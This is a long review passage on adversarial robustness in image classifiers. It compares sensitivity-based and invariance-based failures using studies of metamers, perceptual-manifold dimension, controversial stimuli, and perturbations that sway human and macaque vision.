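Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that adversarial training makes it harder to give two different pictures the same internal activations. If the training made networks ignore meaning at every level, this should have become easier. They used feature matching on ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50s, adjusting a source picture until its activations just before the logits approached those of a target picture.

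With the ordinary network, the altered image often still looked like the source, while with the robust network it came to look like the target, even when the target's class was absent from the training data. When the researchers limited how much the source could change, a small change was still enough to bring the ordinary network's activations close to the target's. The robust network's activations could not get close until the limit was far larger than the bound used in training. Even under a tight limit, visible traces of the target appeared in the image.

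Engstrom and colleagues judged resemblance from the images, without a panel of observers. Later tests with people support the direction of their result, since people recognise metamers of robust networks more easily than those of standard networks, though less easily than photographs. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* also used other networks to assess interpretability, and found that the images an l∞-robust network treated alike were more interpretable on average than those a standard ResNet50 treated alike.

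This result and the MNIST one can both hold because they concern different parts of a network. Suppose a digit classifier gives an image of a 3 a logit of 9 for "3" and 2 for "5". Someone then changes the image into a 5, and the logits become 6 and 5. The activations have moved a long way towards those of a real 5, so they no longer match those of the original image. But the logit for "3" is still the highest, so the classifier wrongly answers "3". The network is sensitive to the change when judged by feature matching, but too invariant when judged by the test from Tramèr and colleagues.

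Adversarial training can shrink the set of images that produce the same activations while expanding the region around each image that gets the same answer. A robust network's activations may therefore contain evidence that an image's meaning has changed even when its final answer stays the same. Level Set Traversal, which tracks the network's confidence in a class instead of all its activations, gave mixed results for robust networks.

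The sizes of the perturbations also differ. Engstrom and colleagues trained their networks with small bounds, while the clearest MNIST failures came from bounds large enough to include many changes that alter a digit's true label. Learning to ignore changes that people also ignore may well bring a network's features closer to human vision, until the bound starts to include changes that people notice.

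### Tests from 2026

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested whether adversarial training helps against large changes that leave a classifier's answer the same. The attack repeatedly lowers the loss for the correct class while keeping the picture at least a set distance from the original. On CIFAR-10, at an l2 distance of 16, the attacked network still classified every picture correctly, while a second network trained separately got 48.5% right. In a pilot study, five people also had more trouble recognizing the changed pictures.

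Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success, which shows that resistance to small perturbations doesn't bring resistance to large ones of this kind. It doesn't show that training makes networks more vulnerable to large perturbations, because the attack already succeeded almost every time on undefended networks and its success rate could hardly have risen. The most distorted pictures look like coloured noise rather than another object, so they are closer to fooling images than to invariance-based examples.

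Image experiments need people, or a substitute for them, to decide whether a label has changed. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, avoided this by using a mathematical task. The input is a set of points joined by edges with different weights, and the network must pick out the edges that connect all the points with the lowest total weight. Attaching a new group of points through a single edge provably leaves the correct answer for the original edges unchanged. Attaching the group through two edges creates a loop, so one of the original edges may no longer belong in the answer.

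Dong and Qin trained a network to ignore the harmless single-edge attachments. These had wrongly changed its answer in 2.91% of cases, and training reduced that to between 0.52% and 2.02%, depending on the method. But the network also responded less often to two-edge attachments that did change the correct answer, in between 66.0% and 79.0% of cases, down from 97.6%. Accuracy on the original 16-point graphs hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the loss. Neither would a test that changed the weight of an existing edge, because the network still responded to about 99.5% of those changes.

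The task has no pixels or norm bounds, so the size of the effect is not evidence about image classifiers. But the result shows that training only on harmless changes can make a network ignore meaningful changes that resemble them. In the MNIST case, by contrast, training with the larger bounds explicitly rewarded networks for ignoring some changes in meaning.

The graph experiment also shows that a network can avoid the trade-off. Dong and Qin divided each graph into blocks whose correct answers don't depend on one another, and ran the conventionally trained network on each block separately. This removed every observed error caused by harmless attachments while keeping the network's accuracy and its response to both kinds of real change. The method works because an exact rule determines which edges can affect one another. By the reasoning of Lemma 4, an equally exact rule for which pixel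 changes alter a photograph's meaning would be as hard to find as a perfect classifier.

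## Are the two failures one fault or two?

The picture of a goose that was turned into a terrier while the network still classified it as a goose is an example of either failure, depending on which photograph we compare it with. Calling the two failures one fault could mean several things. The same pictures might show both failures, the same property of a network might cause both, or the same change to a network might cure both. In ordinary networks, the same pictures often show both. A common cause is plausible, but the case for it has gaps, and two networks that resist small perturbations equally well can differ greatly in which changes to an image they ignore.

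### One picture with two descriptions

Balasubramanian and colleagues used Level Set Traversal on an ordinary ResNet-50 to produce pictures that differed from their target photographs by about 12/255 at the most altered pixel value, with an l2 distance of about 3. An attacker who started from the terrier photograph and wanted the network to classify it as a goose could use the same picture.

The algorithm also depends on the network's sensitivity to tiny changes. At every step, it makes a small correction that raises confidence in "goose", which is the kind of change a targeted attack makes. Without these corrections, the results were visibly different from the targets, with an average LPIPS distance of 0.147 instead of 0.002. As in the two-number classifier, a faint change in one place offsets a visible change in another.

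If this were the whole explanation, a network that resisted faint changes would be much harder to fool in this way. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 partly fits that prediction. Its images were still invariance-based examples, but they were at an l2 distance of about 11 from the target photographs, too far to count as small perturbations of them. The claim that the same pictures show both failures therefore holds well for ordinary networks but much less well for robust ones.

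### A region that reaches almost everywhere

Salvatore and colleagues propose a common cause. They argue that a network accepts so many images as members of each class that every image lies close to every class. They call the set of images that a network confidently assigns to class c its perceptual manifold for that class:

PM = {x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > p₀}

Here D is the number of input values, p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to class c, and p₀ is a threshold, usually 0.9. Nobody can list all the images in such a set, so the researchers collected samples from it:

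1. Start with an image of random noise, in which every value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.
2. Calculate the gradient of the logarithm of the class's probability, and move the image a small step in the direction that raises it.
3. Move any value that has left the range from 0 to 1 back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability passes the threshold.

They then measured how many directions the samples spread out in, using the participation ratio. If λ₁ to λ_D are the variances of the samples along D independent directions (the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix), the ratio is

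d = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

Three equal variances give a ratio of 3. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the spread is in one direction. The table compares the ratio for images the networks accepted with that for natural photographs of a class.

| Network | Input values | Images the network accepts | Natural photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
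| CLIP with 32 × 32 images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP with full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A second measure of dimension, which compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for the photographs. Since volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks accept exponentially more images than people do, which they call "exponential misalignment".

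CLIP has no fixed classes, so all images whose cosine similarity with a given text was at least 0.6 counted as a class. Photographs of cats typically score only about 0.3 with a simple description such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. The threshold therefore excludes most real photographs of cats, but the search easily finds images that pass it and look like static to people.

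As a control, the researchers repeated the full-size search with a meaningless string of letters in place of a description. The images that matched the gibberish had about the same dimension as those that matched "a photo of a bedroom". The high dimension therefore comes either from how CLIP responds to static in general or from how the researchers drew their samples, not from the variety of bedrooms.

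Even if these regions are as large as they seem, most of the samples are not invariance-based examples. People would see static in them rather than another kind of object, so they belong to the garbage class that Tramèr and colleagues defined. The study mainly links adversarial examples to fooling images. The Level Set Traversal results are needed to show that the same regions also include pictures people would confidently call something else.

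### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues explain the link between dimension and vulnerability with a simplified model. They replace the network's region with a filled ellipsoid that has d dimensions, place its centre at random in the space of images, and ask how far a random image x is from it. The expected squared distance is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is a typical radius of the ellipsoid.

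The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, each of which adds 1/6 to the squared distance. This is because a random value between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the difference between the image and the centre has a variance of 1/6 in each direction. The second term comes from the d directions in which the ellipsoid does have extent, where only the part of the distance beyond its surface counts.

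With 3,072 input values and a ten-dimensional ellipsoid, the squared distance is about 510, nearly the same as the average of 512 between two random images. With 3,060 dimensions, the first term falls to 2. In a simulation of a full-dimensional ellipsoid, the total was about 50. (For the radii in that simulation, the formula gives only about 11, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.)

A squared distance of 50 is an l2 distance of about 7, while changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it only 1.74. The model shows why a higher dimension should bring a region closer, but it doesn't show that dimension alone brings it close enough for an imperceptible attack. Showing that requires measurements of real networks.

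The researchers made those measurements on 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robust accuracy. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional regions, and the search had to move further from the starting noise to reach them. The squared distance was close to zero for the highest-dimensional regions and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. When the search started from natural photographs instead of noise, the distances were slightly shorter, but the networks ranked in much the same order. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

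Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had a participation ratio of about 250, compared with 10 for photographs. The ratio varied between classes. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, it was 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and samples from these three classes looked like the animals. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, it ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and none of the samples were recognisable.

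These results are consistent with the two failures sharing a cause, since networks that resist attack also tend to accept less static. But the relationship is weak at low levels of robust accuracy, which can rise from 0% to 43% while the ratio for one class falls only from about 3,060 to 3,016.

The fixed threshold of 0.9 also affects the comparison. An ordinary network often gives at least 95% probability to ordinary photographs, but a robust one gives only 60% to 70% to the test pictures it classifies correctly. To pass 0.9 on a robust network, the search has to produce an image that scores higher than most real photographs. This stricter requirement may account for part of the difference in dimension. In two cases involving very robust networks, the search never reached the threshold for one of the classes.

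### Does starting from noise inflate the dimension?

If a network's region is very close to every noise image, the search needs to change the noise only slightly, and the samples remain almost pure noise. The participation ratio then mostly describes the starting images. We can check this by working out the ratio for noise that no network has altered. For N images of independent noise, it is about

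D / (1 + D/N).

With a million images, as in the study, this gives about 3,063 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 130,800 for ImageNet. The reported figures for ordinary networks are about 3,060 and over 130,000. The researchers would therefore have found almost the same dimensions by measuring the noise itself, without the search.

The finding still shows a real fault, since a tiny change to almost any image of static can make a classifier confidently label it "cat". But the dimension adds little to this, and its correlation with distance partly results from the method. The further the search has to move an image, the less the result resembles noise, so the participation ratio tends to fall as the distance grows. The figure of 250 for robust networks is more informative because the search had to change those images substantially.

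A high participation ratio doesn't prove that a region has a large volume. For example, 3,072 black images, each with a different value set to 1, have a participation ratio of 3,071, although they are only isolated points. A real network's region is certainly larger than that, since small changes rarely lower a very high confidence much. Still, concluding from a region's high dimension that it contains "exponentially many" images requires a measurement of its volume, which the ratio doesn't provide.

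*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study that didn't start from noise, also found very high dimensions, using random slices through the space of images. Two flat sets usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least D, the dimension of the space they are in. In three dimensions, for example, a line and a plane usually meet, but two lines usually don't. So if a random slice needs k dimensions to reliably meet a region, the region has about D − k dimensions.

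To apply this to a network, the researchers took a training image of one class and a random slice passing through it. They searched the slice for an image that the network assigned to another class with at least 50% probability, then repeated the search with slices of more dimensions. For a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to find such an image for every class, which puts all the regions above 3,000 dimensions. The choice of starting images made no difference.

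The high dimension is therefore not just a product of starting from noise. But this method measures "effective" dimension, which depends on how wide a region looks from the starting point. Just as a coin held near the eye can cover the moon, a small region can have a high effective dimension if it is close enough to the starting point. Both methods combine a region's size with its nearness, and nearness is what the theory is supposed to explain.

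Fort and colleagues also found the opposite relationship with robustness. Networks with higher-dimensional regions were better at classifying pictures with random noise and pictures with the 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, in a standard test. The dimension was also higher with more training data and in wider networks, while training on random labels lowered it. The exception was combining several networks, which improved performance but lowered the dimension. Two of the researchers, Fort and Ganguli, also worked on the 2026 study.

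Both results can be right, because resisting random damage differs from resisting an attack. Adversarial training may also change a network's regions in a way that more data or greater width doesn't. But the reversal is surprising, since Fort and colleagues chose random noise partly because earlier work had found that it helped predict adversarial robustness. At the least, a lower dimension can't be a general sign of a better network.

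### Photographs are not all that people recognise

The participation ratio of 10 describes the photographs in CIFAR-10, not all the images that people would accept as members of a class. People also recognise cats in drawings, through rain and on a badly tuned television. In the strict mathematical sense, the set of images that people call cats has all 3,072 dimensions, because people would still see a cat after a tiny change to any of the values.

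Such tiny changes have little effect on the participation ratio, but strong ones can raise it. If we add independent noise to the photographs until the total variance doubles, the ratio rises from 10 to about 40. People can recognise many objects through heavy noise, though probably fewer in pictures as small as these. Adding drawings, unusual backgrounds and other variations could raise the ratio further.

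A fair comparison would sample people's categories the same way as the network's, by starting from noise and changing it until an observer confidently saw a cat. That would be very slow without a gradient for the observer, so the human figure is unknown. Comparing 10 with 3,060 exaggerates the gap, but it is probably still large, because people don't see cats in ordinary static, while the networks classify it as a cat after changes too small to give it any visible structure.

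These results support a common cause in a limited sense. Ordinary networks assign confident labels throughout the space of possible images, including to images very close to photographs of other things. As a result, small attacks can succeed, and a network can give the same label to images with nothing visible in common. But the results don't show that high dimension is the cause, or that reducing one failure would reduce the other.

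### Why resisting attacks need not fix metamers

Feather and colleagues used a diagram of overlapping sets to show how the failures can come apart. For any photograph, they consider four sets of images:

- the images that people put in the same class as the photograph;
- within that set, the images that people can't tell from the photograph;
- the images that the network puts in the same class as the photograph;
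- within that set, the network's metamers of the photograph at a chosen stage.

Resisting imperceptible attacks doesn't imply passing the metamer test, or vice versa. A network resists imperceptible attacks if it gives the photograph's class to every image that people can't tell from the photograph. It passes the metamer test if people give the photograph's class to all of the network's metamers of the photograph.

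Suppose a network correctly classifies a dog photograph and every image that looks identical to it, but also classifies many images of static as "dog". No imperceptible change to the photograph can fool this network, but some of the photograph's metamers for the network could be static. In the opposite case, a network copies its input from layer to layer and then classifies it with a fragile rule at the last step. It passes the metamer test at every stage before that step, but a tiny perturbation can still change its answer.

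The diagram also shows a gap in the argument about large regions. A "goose" region causes a sensitivity-based example only where it overlaps the images that people can't tell from a photograph of something else. Adversarial training could remove the region from the neighbourhood of real photographs and leave it in place everywhere else, so it could fix one failure without fixing the other even if both had the same cause.

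### What happens across many networks

Feather and colleagues tested whether the two conditions go together in practice by comparing 26 vision networks. They measured each network's robustness as its accuracy under l2 attacks of size 3 and l∞ attacks of size 4/255, relative to its accuracy on unmodified pictures. The rank correlation between robustness and how often people recognised metamers from the network's final stage was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

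Most of this correlation came from the gap between the adversarially trained networks and the rest, which were less robust and had less recognisable metamers. Two such clusters can produce a high correlation even with no trend within either. Auditory networks showed the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.63 across 17 networks and no obvious trend among the adversarially trained ones.

The researchers then tested 25 adversarially trained vision networks from RobustBench. The networks varied widely in both their robustness and the recognisability of their metamers, but the correlation between the two was only 0.31 and not statistically significant (P = 0.099). The researchers conclude that adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable through something other than robustness itself.

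The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. With 25 networks, a measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship could still exist. Uneven sampling of metamers could also obscure a trend. The result does rule out using robust accuracy as a substitute for the metamer test, because the relative robustness of two adversarially trained networks is a poor guide to which has the more recognisable metamers.

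Salvatore and colleagues' samples seem to suggest a closer link, because recognisable animals appeared only in the more robust networks. But the two studies differed in ways that can make one trend strong and the other weak. Salvatore and colleagues judged their samples by eye, while Feather and colleagues ran a recognition test with many participants. A sample from a perceptual manifold only has to get a high probability for one class, whereas a metamer has to reproduce a whole stage of activations. The samples also came from CIFAR-10 networks, while the metamers came from ImageNet photographs.

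Resistance to non-adversarial changes didn't predict metamer recognition either. Across the 26 networks, recognition wasn't significantly correlated with performance on either of two tests of unusual pictures, including damaged photographs, line drawings and silhouettes (correlations of −0.16 and −0.17).

### Two versions of AlexNet

A comparison of two modified AlexNets gives clearer evidence because they share most of their design. LowpassAlexNet is the version from the metamer experiments that blurs its activations to reduce aliasing. VOneAlexNet begins with a block modelled on the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. This block uses fixed filters that respond to stripes of particular widths and angles, and the researchers added noise to its responses during training.

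LowpassAlexNet and VOneAlexNet were both more robust than an ordinary AlexNet, and Feather and colleagues found no significant difference between the two for any type of attack they tried. The two networks were also about equally resistant to fooling images and to feature matching. But the 20 participants recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers much more often than VOneAlexNet's. This difference was mostly at the intermediate stages.

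This is the best evidence that the two failures don't share a single fix. Two changes to the same network gave about the same protection against small perturbations, but only one greatly improved what people could recognise. The feature-matching result is particularly useful because feature matching and the metamer search both match activations inside the network. They differ mainly in the starting image and in how far the search may change it.

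The comparison is also limited to one old design, and neither version was adversarially trained. Failing to find a difference in robustness doesn't prove there is none, although any difference must be small compared with the gap between these networks and the ordinary one.

### The largest stretch and the smallest

Balasubramanian and colleagues describe a mathematical case in which the two failures come from different directions of change. Suppose a network only multiplies its input by a square matrix of weights, A. Changing the input by v then changes the output by Av. The ratio ‖Av‖/‖v‖ measures how much the network stretches or shrinks the change. The maximum and minimum of this ratio are the largest and smallest singular values of A, σ_max and σ_min.

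For example, suppose the network multiplies x₁ by 0.1 and x₂ by 10. Changing x₂ by 0.1 moves the output by 1, but x₁ has to change by 10 to have the same effect. An attacker who wants a large effect from a small change would alter x₂, while one who wants a large change with little effect would alter x₁, so the two attacks use perpendicular directions.

The ratio σ_max/σ_min, called the condition number, is 100 here. Dividing all the weights by 10 reduces σ_max from 10 to 1, which makes the network less sensitive. But it also reduces σ_min from 0.1 to 0.01, so still larger changes in x₁ have little effect on the output. Balasubramanian and colleagues call this an "inescapable compromise", but it is inescapable only while the condition number stays high. A network that multiplied both inputs by 1 would have neither failure.

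This supports the view that there are two faults, in the sense that two separate numbers describe them. A designer could raise σ_min without changing σ_max, or the reverse. But neither number measures whether the network's judgments match people's. If people care only about x₂, a network that stretches x₂ and shrinks x₁ is behaving correctly, even with a condition number of 100. Both extremes become faults when the network stretches changes that people ignore and shrinks the ones they care about.

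The two-number classifier from earlier has one output, and a single correction, using x₁ alone, fixes both failures. Real classifiers fall somewhere between these cases. They have many outputs, but nearly all directions still have zero stretch at the logits, so it matters which directions those are.

### Connected and isolated examples

The remaining argument for two faults is that confidence stays high in an ordinary ResNet-50 along the straight lines from source photographs to Level Set Traversal results, but collapses between a standard adversarial example and a real photograph of the target class.

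Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that standard attacks are not enough to study the regions of high confidence. The collapse suggests that many ordinary adversarial examples are in a different part of the region from real photographs of the class, or at least that confidence does not stay high along the straight path between them.

But the difference may come from the search method instead of the type of failure. If we run Level Set Traversal the other way, from the terrier towards the goose, the result looks like the goose photograph, with no value changed by more than about 12/255, but the network classifies it as a terrier. This makes it a sensitivity-based example relative to the goose photograph, yet it is connected to the real terrier by a path along which the network's confidence in "terrier" stays high.

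Ordinary networks therefore have connected sensitivity-based examples as well as isolated ones. A standard attack is not designed to find the connected ones, because it optimizes only for high confidence at the end, whereas Level Set Traversal maintains confidence at every step. The attack also had to stay within a fixed distance of its starting photograph, a limit that Level Set Traversal did not have. A fairer test would be to look for connected examples within the bound that attacks normally use, such as 4/255 for ImageNet.

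## Do robust classifiers categorise images as people do?

A classifier can label almost every test photograph correctly and still draw the boundaries between classes in different places than people do. Ordinary photographs rarely reveal this, because accurate classifiers give the same answers to most of them. Researchers can test for it by creating images on which two classifiers disagree and asking people which label is right. In a 2026 test of four highly robust ImageNet classifiers, none agreed with people reliably more often than the others. Yet robust networks are good at predicting which small changes to a picture will alter a person's answer. Some perturbations designed for networks also sway people slightly, which complicates using human judgment as the standard.

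### Images that divide two classifiers

*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) introduced this kind of test. If one classifier confidently calls an image a 7 and another confidently calls it a 3, at least one of them must be wrong. Searching for such an image requires no assumption about its true label, whereas an attack within a norm bound relies on the assumption that the label stays the same. People judge the image only once it is finished. Golan and colleagues describe an adversarial example as a special case, an image that is controversial between a classifier and the oracle.

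In its simplest form, the score that the search tries to raise is

min{ p_A(a | x), p_B(b | x) }.

Here p_A(a | x) is the probability classifier A gives class a for image x, and p_B(b | x) is the probability classifier B gives class b. If A gives 0.95 to "7" and B gives 0.8 to "3", the score is the smaller value, 0.8. An image scores highly only when both probabilities are high. The search starts from random noise and follows the gradient of a slightly longer version of this formula.

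In the first experiment, 30 people rated how likely it was that each digit appeared in an image. They saw 720 controversial images, made with nine MNIST classifiers, and 100 ordinary digits. When both classifiers in a pair had ordinary training, the images usually looked meaningless, which is evidence against both. ABS, which learns what each digit looks like instead of only how to tell digits apart, predicted people's ratings best. A network with l2 adversarial training was in the next-best group, and one with l∞ adversarial training did significantly worse.

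Adversarial training did better in the second experiment, which used seven CIFAR-10 classifiers and 60 people. Only a hybrid that learned both to classify images and to model their appearance predicted people's ratings better than the two adversarially trained networks. On the controversial images alone, the hybrid had no significant advantage over them. But no classifier in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other participants did.

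### Four robust ImageNet classifiers

Reznik and colleagues note that controversial images made with two robust classifiers were often unrecognisable, much like fooling images. They generated their own images with BigGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture resembling those in ImageNet. These images don't always look natural, but they all contain something like an object.

The four classifiers were ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L. The first two are convolutional networks and the others are transformers. For each image, the researchers chose two classifiers and gave each a different target class, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for a suitable image:

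1. Generate 22 candidates, each a list of 130 numbers. Two of the numbers set the mix of the two classes, and the rest control everything else about the picture.
2. Turn each candidate into a picture with BigGAN and run it through both classifiers.
3. Calculate −log p₁(lion) − log p₂(race car), which is close to zero only if each classifier is confident of its own target.
4. Generate new candidates that resemble the best ones, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.

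This search needs only the classifiers' probabilities, so a defence that makes gradients uninformative can't stop it from working. The eight possible classes gave 56 ordered pairs of targets for each of the six pairs of classifiers. The researchers kept the three most controversial images for every combination, 1,008 in total.

Sixty online participants then chose between the two target classes, with no time limit, and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Each image received ten judgments. Each model matched a participant's choice about half the time on the images aimed at it: 51.3% for ResNet-101, 50.8% for ConvNeXt-L, 49.3% for Swin-L and 48.6% for ViT-B. The majority vote of the other nine participants matched that participant's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

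### Why the average had to be 50%

The design forces these scores to average 50%, which makes the classifiers look as if they were guessing. Each image compares two classifiers on two options, so whichever option a participant picks, one classifier is right and the other is wrong. The four scores above average exactly 50.0%.

People did not clearly side with either classifier in any pair. Each classifier's share of their choices was between 42.1% and 57.9%, and none of the six splits differed significantly from 50–50.

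Reznik and colleagues used a simulation to address the concern that their design forced the result. They replaced the human answers with simulated ones based on the preferences of one classifier at a time, with enough random variation to match the real participants' level of disagreement. That classifier then scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on the images aimed at it. Any one of the four classifiers could therefore have scored about as well as the human majority, but not all four at once. If one had scored 86%, the other three would have averaged about 38%.

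An even split also doesn't show how much the classifiers differ from people. Four nearly perfect classifiers could split evenly too, because the search looks for the rare images on which they fail. Such failures don't seem hard to find, however, since eight searches per combination were enough to produce 991 of the 1,008 images. Some images were also clear enough that all ten participants chose the same class, and in each of these cases one of the two robust classifiers had favoured the class they all rejected.

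A second measure takes account of how strongly each classifier preferred its answer and how confident the participants were. It runs from −1 to 1, and the design doesn't force its average to zero. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.148 and ResNet-101 scored 0.102, both significantly above zero, while the two transformers' scores were not detectably different from zero. The convolutional networks' preferences were therefore weakly related to people's.

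### Seventeen classifiers that nobody targeted

Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust networks from RobustBench on all 1,008 images. This comparison is fairer because these networks played no part in making the images, so their average was not forced to be 50%.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A participant and one of the 17 untargeted classifiers | 67.3% on average (60.7% to 73.2%) |
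| Two of the untargeted classifiers | 67.2% |
| Two participants | 81.3% |
| A participant and the majority of the other nine | 85.9% |

The untargeted classifiers agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, 14 percentage points less than the 81.3% agreement between two people (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Guessing would give 50%, so the classifiers were a little over halfway between chance and the agreement between two people. Even the best of them, at 73.2%, agreed with participants less than participants typically agreed with one another.

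The four original classifiers also improved when they judged images made for other pairs, to between 64.6% and 72.0%. Much of what the search exploits is therefore specific to the targeted classifier, like the peculiar invariances of networks in the metamer experiments. The untargeted classifiers agreed with one another no more than they agreed with people, which is evidence against the idea that all robust networks share a single way of seeing that differs from ours.

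The figure of 67.3% doesn't apply to ordinary photographs. Whenever people agreed on an image's label, at least one robust classifier had already got that image wrong, and images that fool one network often fool similar ones. The 17 networks have the same training goal as the targeted classifiers, and some share their basic design, so the images probably favoured people over the networks.

More robust classifiers were not detectably closer to people. The six correlations between the two measures of agreement and network size, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under PGD ranged from −0.312 to 0.147, and none was significant. But with only 17 networks, the highest is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6. The study included no classifiers with ordinary training, so it didn't test whether adversarial training brings a network closer to people. Golan and colleagues' CIFAR-10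 results suggest that it does.

### Robust networks can change a person's mind

Gaziv and colleagues provide the strongest behavioural evidence that robust networks share something with human vision. In their 2023 experiment, perturbations made with a robust ResNet50 often led people to report whatever animal the researchers had chosen. A perturbation with an l2 size of 30 visibly changes the image, shifting a typical pixel value by about 20 on the 0–255 brightness scale, but it is small compared with the typical l2 distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs.

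The effect depends on the direction of the change, not just its size. The researchers estimate that people's answers withstand random changes up to this size. Moving a picture the same distance towards a real photograph of the target animal also had almost no effect. The robust network identified the unusual directions in which a small change strongly affects people's answers.

The effect held for other pictures and viewing times. When the researchers started from pictures collected from the internet and social media instead of ImageNet, the 119 participants chose the target almost as often, 55% of the time. In follow-up tests, varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to how much people's answers were disrupted.

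A network can predict people's responses this well and still disagree with them about so many of the BigGAN images if both respond to the same change but put the category boundary in different places. Suppose a person labels an image by the sign of x₁, while a classifier uses the sign of x₁ − 0.4. Raising x₁ makes both more likely to answer "positive", so a perturbation designed for the classifier also works on the person. But if x₁ is 0.2, the person answers "positive" and the classifier answers "negative". Reznik and colleagues make the same general point, that an effect can transfer from a network to people even when the two correspond only partly.

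The type of training may also matter. Gaziv and colleagues found that networks with l∞ adversarial training were significantly worse at steering people's answers than networks with l2 training. All 21 classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested came from the l∞ setting, and they acknowledge their results may not extend to other kinds of robustness.

### Steering activity in a monkey's brain

Robust networks can also predict the effects of small changes on brain activity. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of three macaques. This is the highest stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. The experiments took two days:

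1. On the first day, the researchers showed a monkey more than 10,000 photographs and recorded the responses at about ten sites in its cortex.
2. Overnight, they fitted a simple mapping from the activations of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to those responses. They then used PGD to find small changes to new photographs that should raise the activity of chosen sites and leave the others alone.
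3. On the second day, they showed the monkey the original and altered photographs and recorded from the same sites.

They measured the effects in standard deviations of a site's normal response to photographs. In one example, targeting three sites separately raised their responses by an average of 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations. The first site normally produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second, and the altered photographs raised its average rate to 514. In tests that targeted combinations of sites, the intended effect was typically 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times the unintended effect on each image.

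The network consistently predicted larger and more precise effects than the monkeys showed. The researchers found a similar shortfall in a simulation where a sample of units from the same network stood in for the monkey, so errors in the mapping could explain part of the shortfall. They suggest that each animal may also have peculiarities that no single network can capture.

The altered photographs looked almost unchanged to the researchers, who infer that many different states of this brain area may produce nearly the same experience. If so, a primate brain also has early stages that respond strongly to a small change and later stages that respond little to it. But nobody tested what the monkeys saw or asked people to compare the photographs under controlled conditions.

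### Fooling people who have little time

So far, human judgement has served as the standard for the correct label. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether people make some of the same mistakes as networks. They could not compute a gradient for the brain, so they made perturbations that fooled ten ImageNet networks at once and relied on these transferring to people. Each picture was blurred roughly as the eye would blur it before the networks classified it.

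The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbation changed each pixel value by at most 32 of the 255 brightness levels. People could notice this change, but it generally didn't alter their answer when they had time to look.

Any visible perturbation might cause errors by spoiling the picture. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its overall properties but almost eliminated its effect on networks. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) later analysed the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the real perturbations than with the upside-down ones, a difference of about two-thirds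 of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.66).

The upside-down control isn't perfect, because a perturbation fitted to a picture may cover important details that the flipped perturbation misses. In a version of the cat and dog task with unlimited time, people still made slightly more errors with the real perturbations than with the flipped ones (13.5% against 8.9%). Veerabadran and colleagues accept that covered details could explain part of the original effect.

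Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures for which neither answer was correct, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" in a session about cats and dogs. Participants chose the targeted class more often than chance in all three groups of animals and vegetables. This result is harder to explain as an effect of covering up parts of the image, because that wouldn't by itself make an aeroplane look more like a dog than a cat.

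### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight experiments with 1,800 participants, who had unlimited time to respond. In most of the experiments, participants guessed which label a machine had given to an adversarial image. Between 81% and 98% of participants did better than chance, depending on the experiment.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that these percentages exaggerate the agreement. With 48 images and 48 labels, a participant needed only two matches to count as above chance. By this method, even people answering blindfolded would appear to show 45% agreement. Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated how often people actually chose the machine's label:

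| Images | Choices | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images with visible shapes | Machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| The same images | Machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| The same images | 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| The same images, asking "What is this?" | 48 labels | 10.0% | 2.1% |
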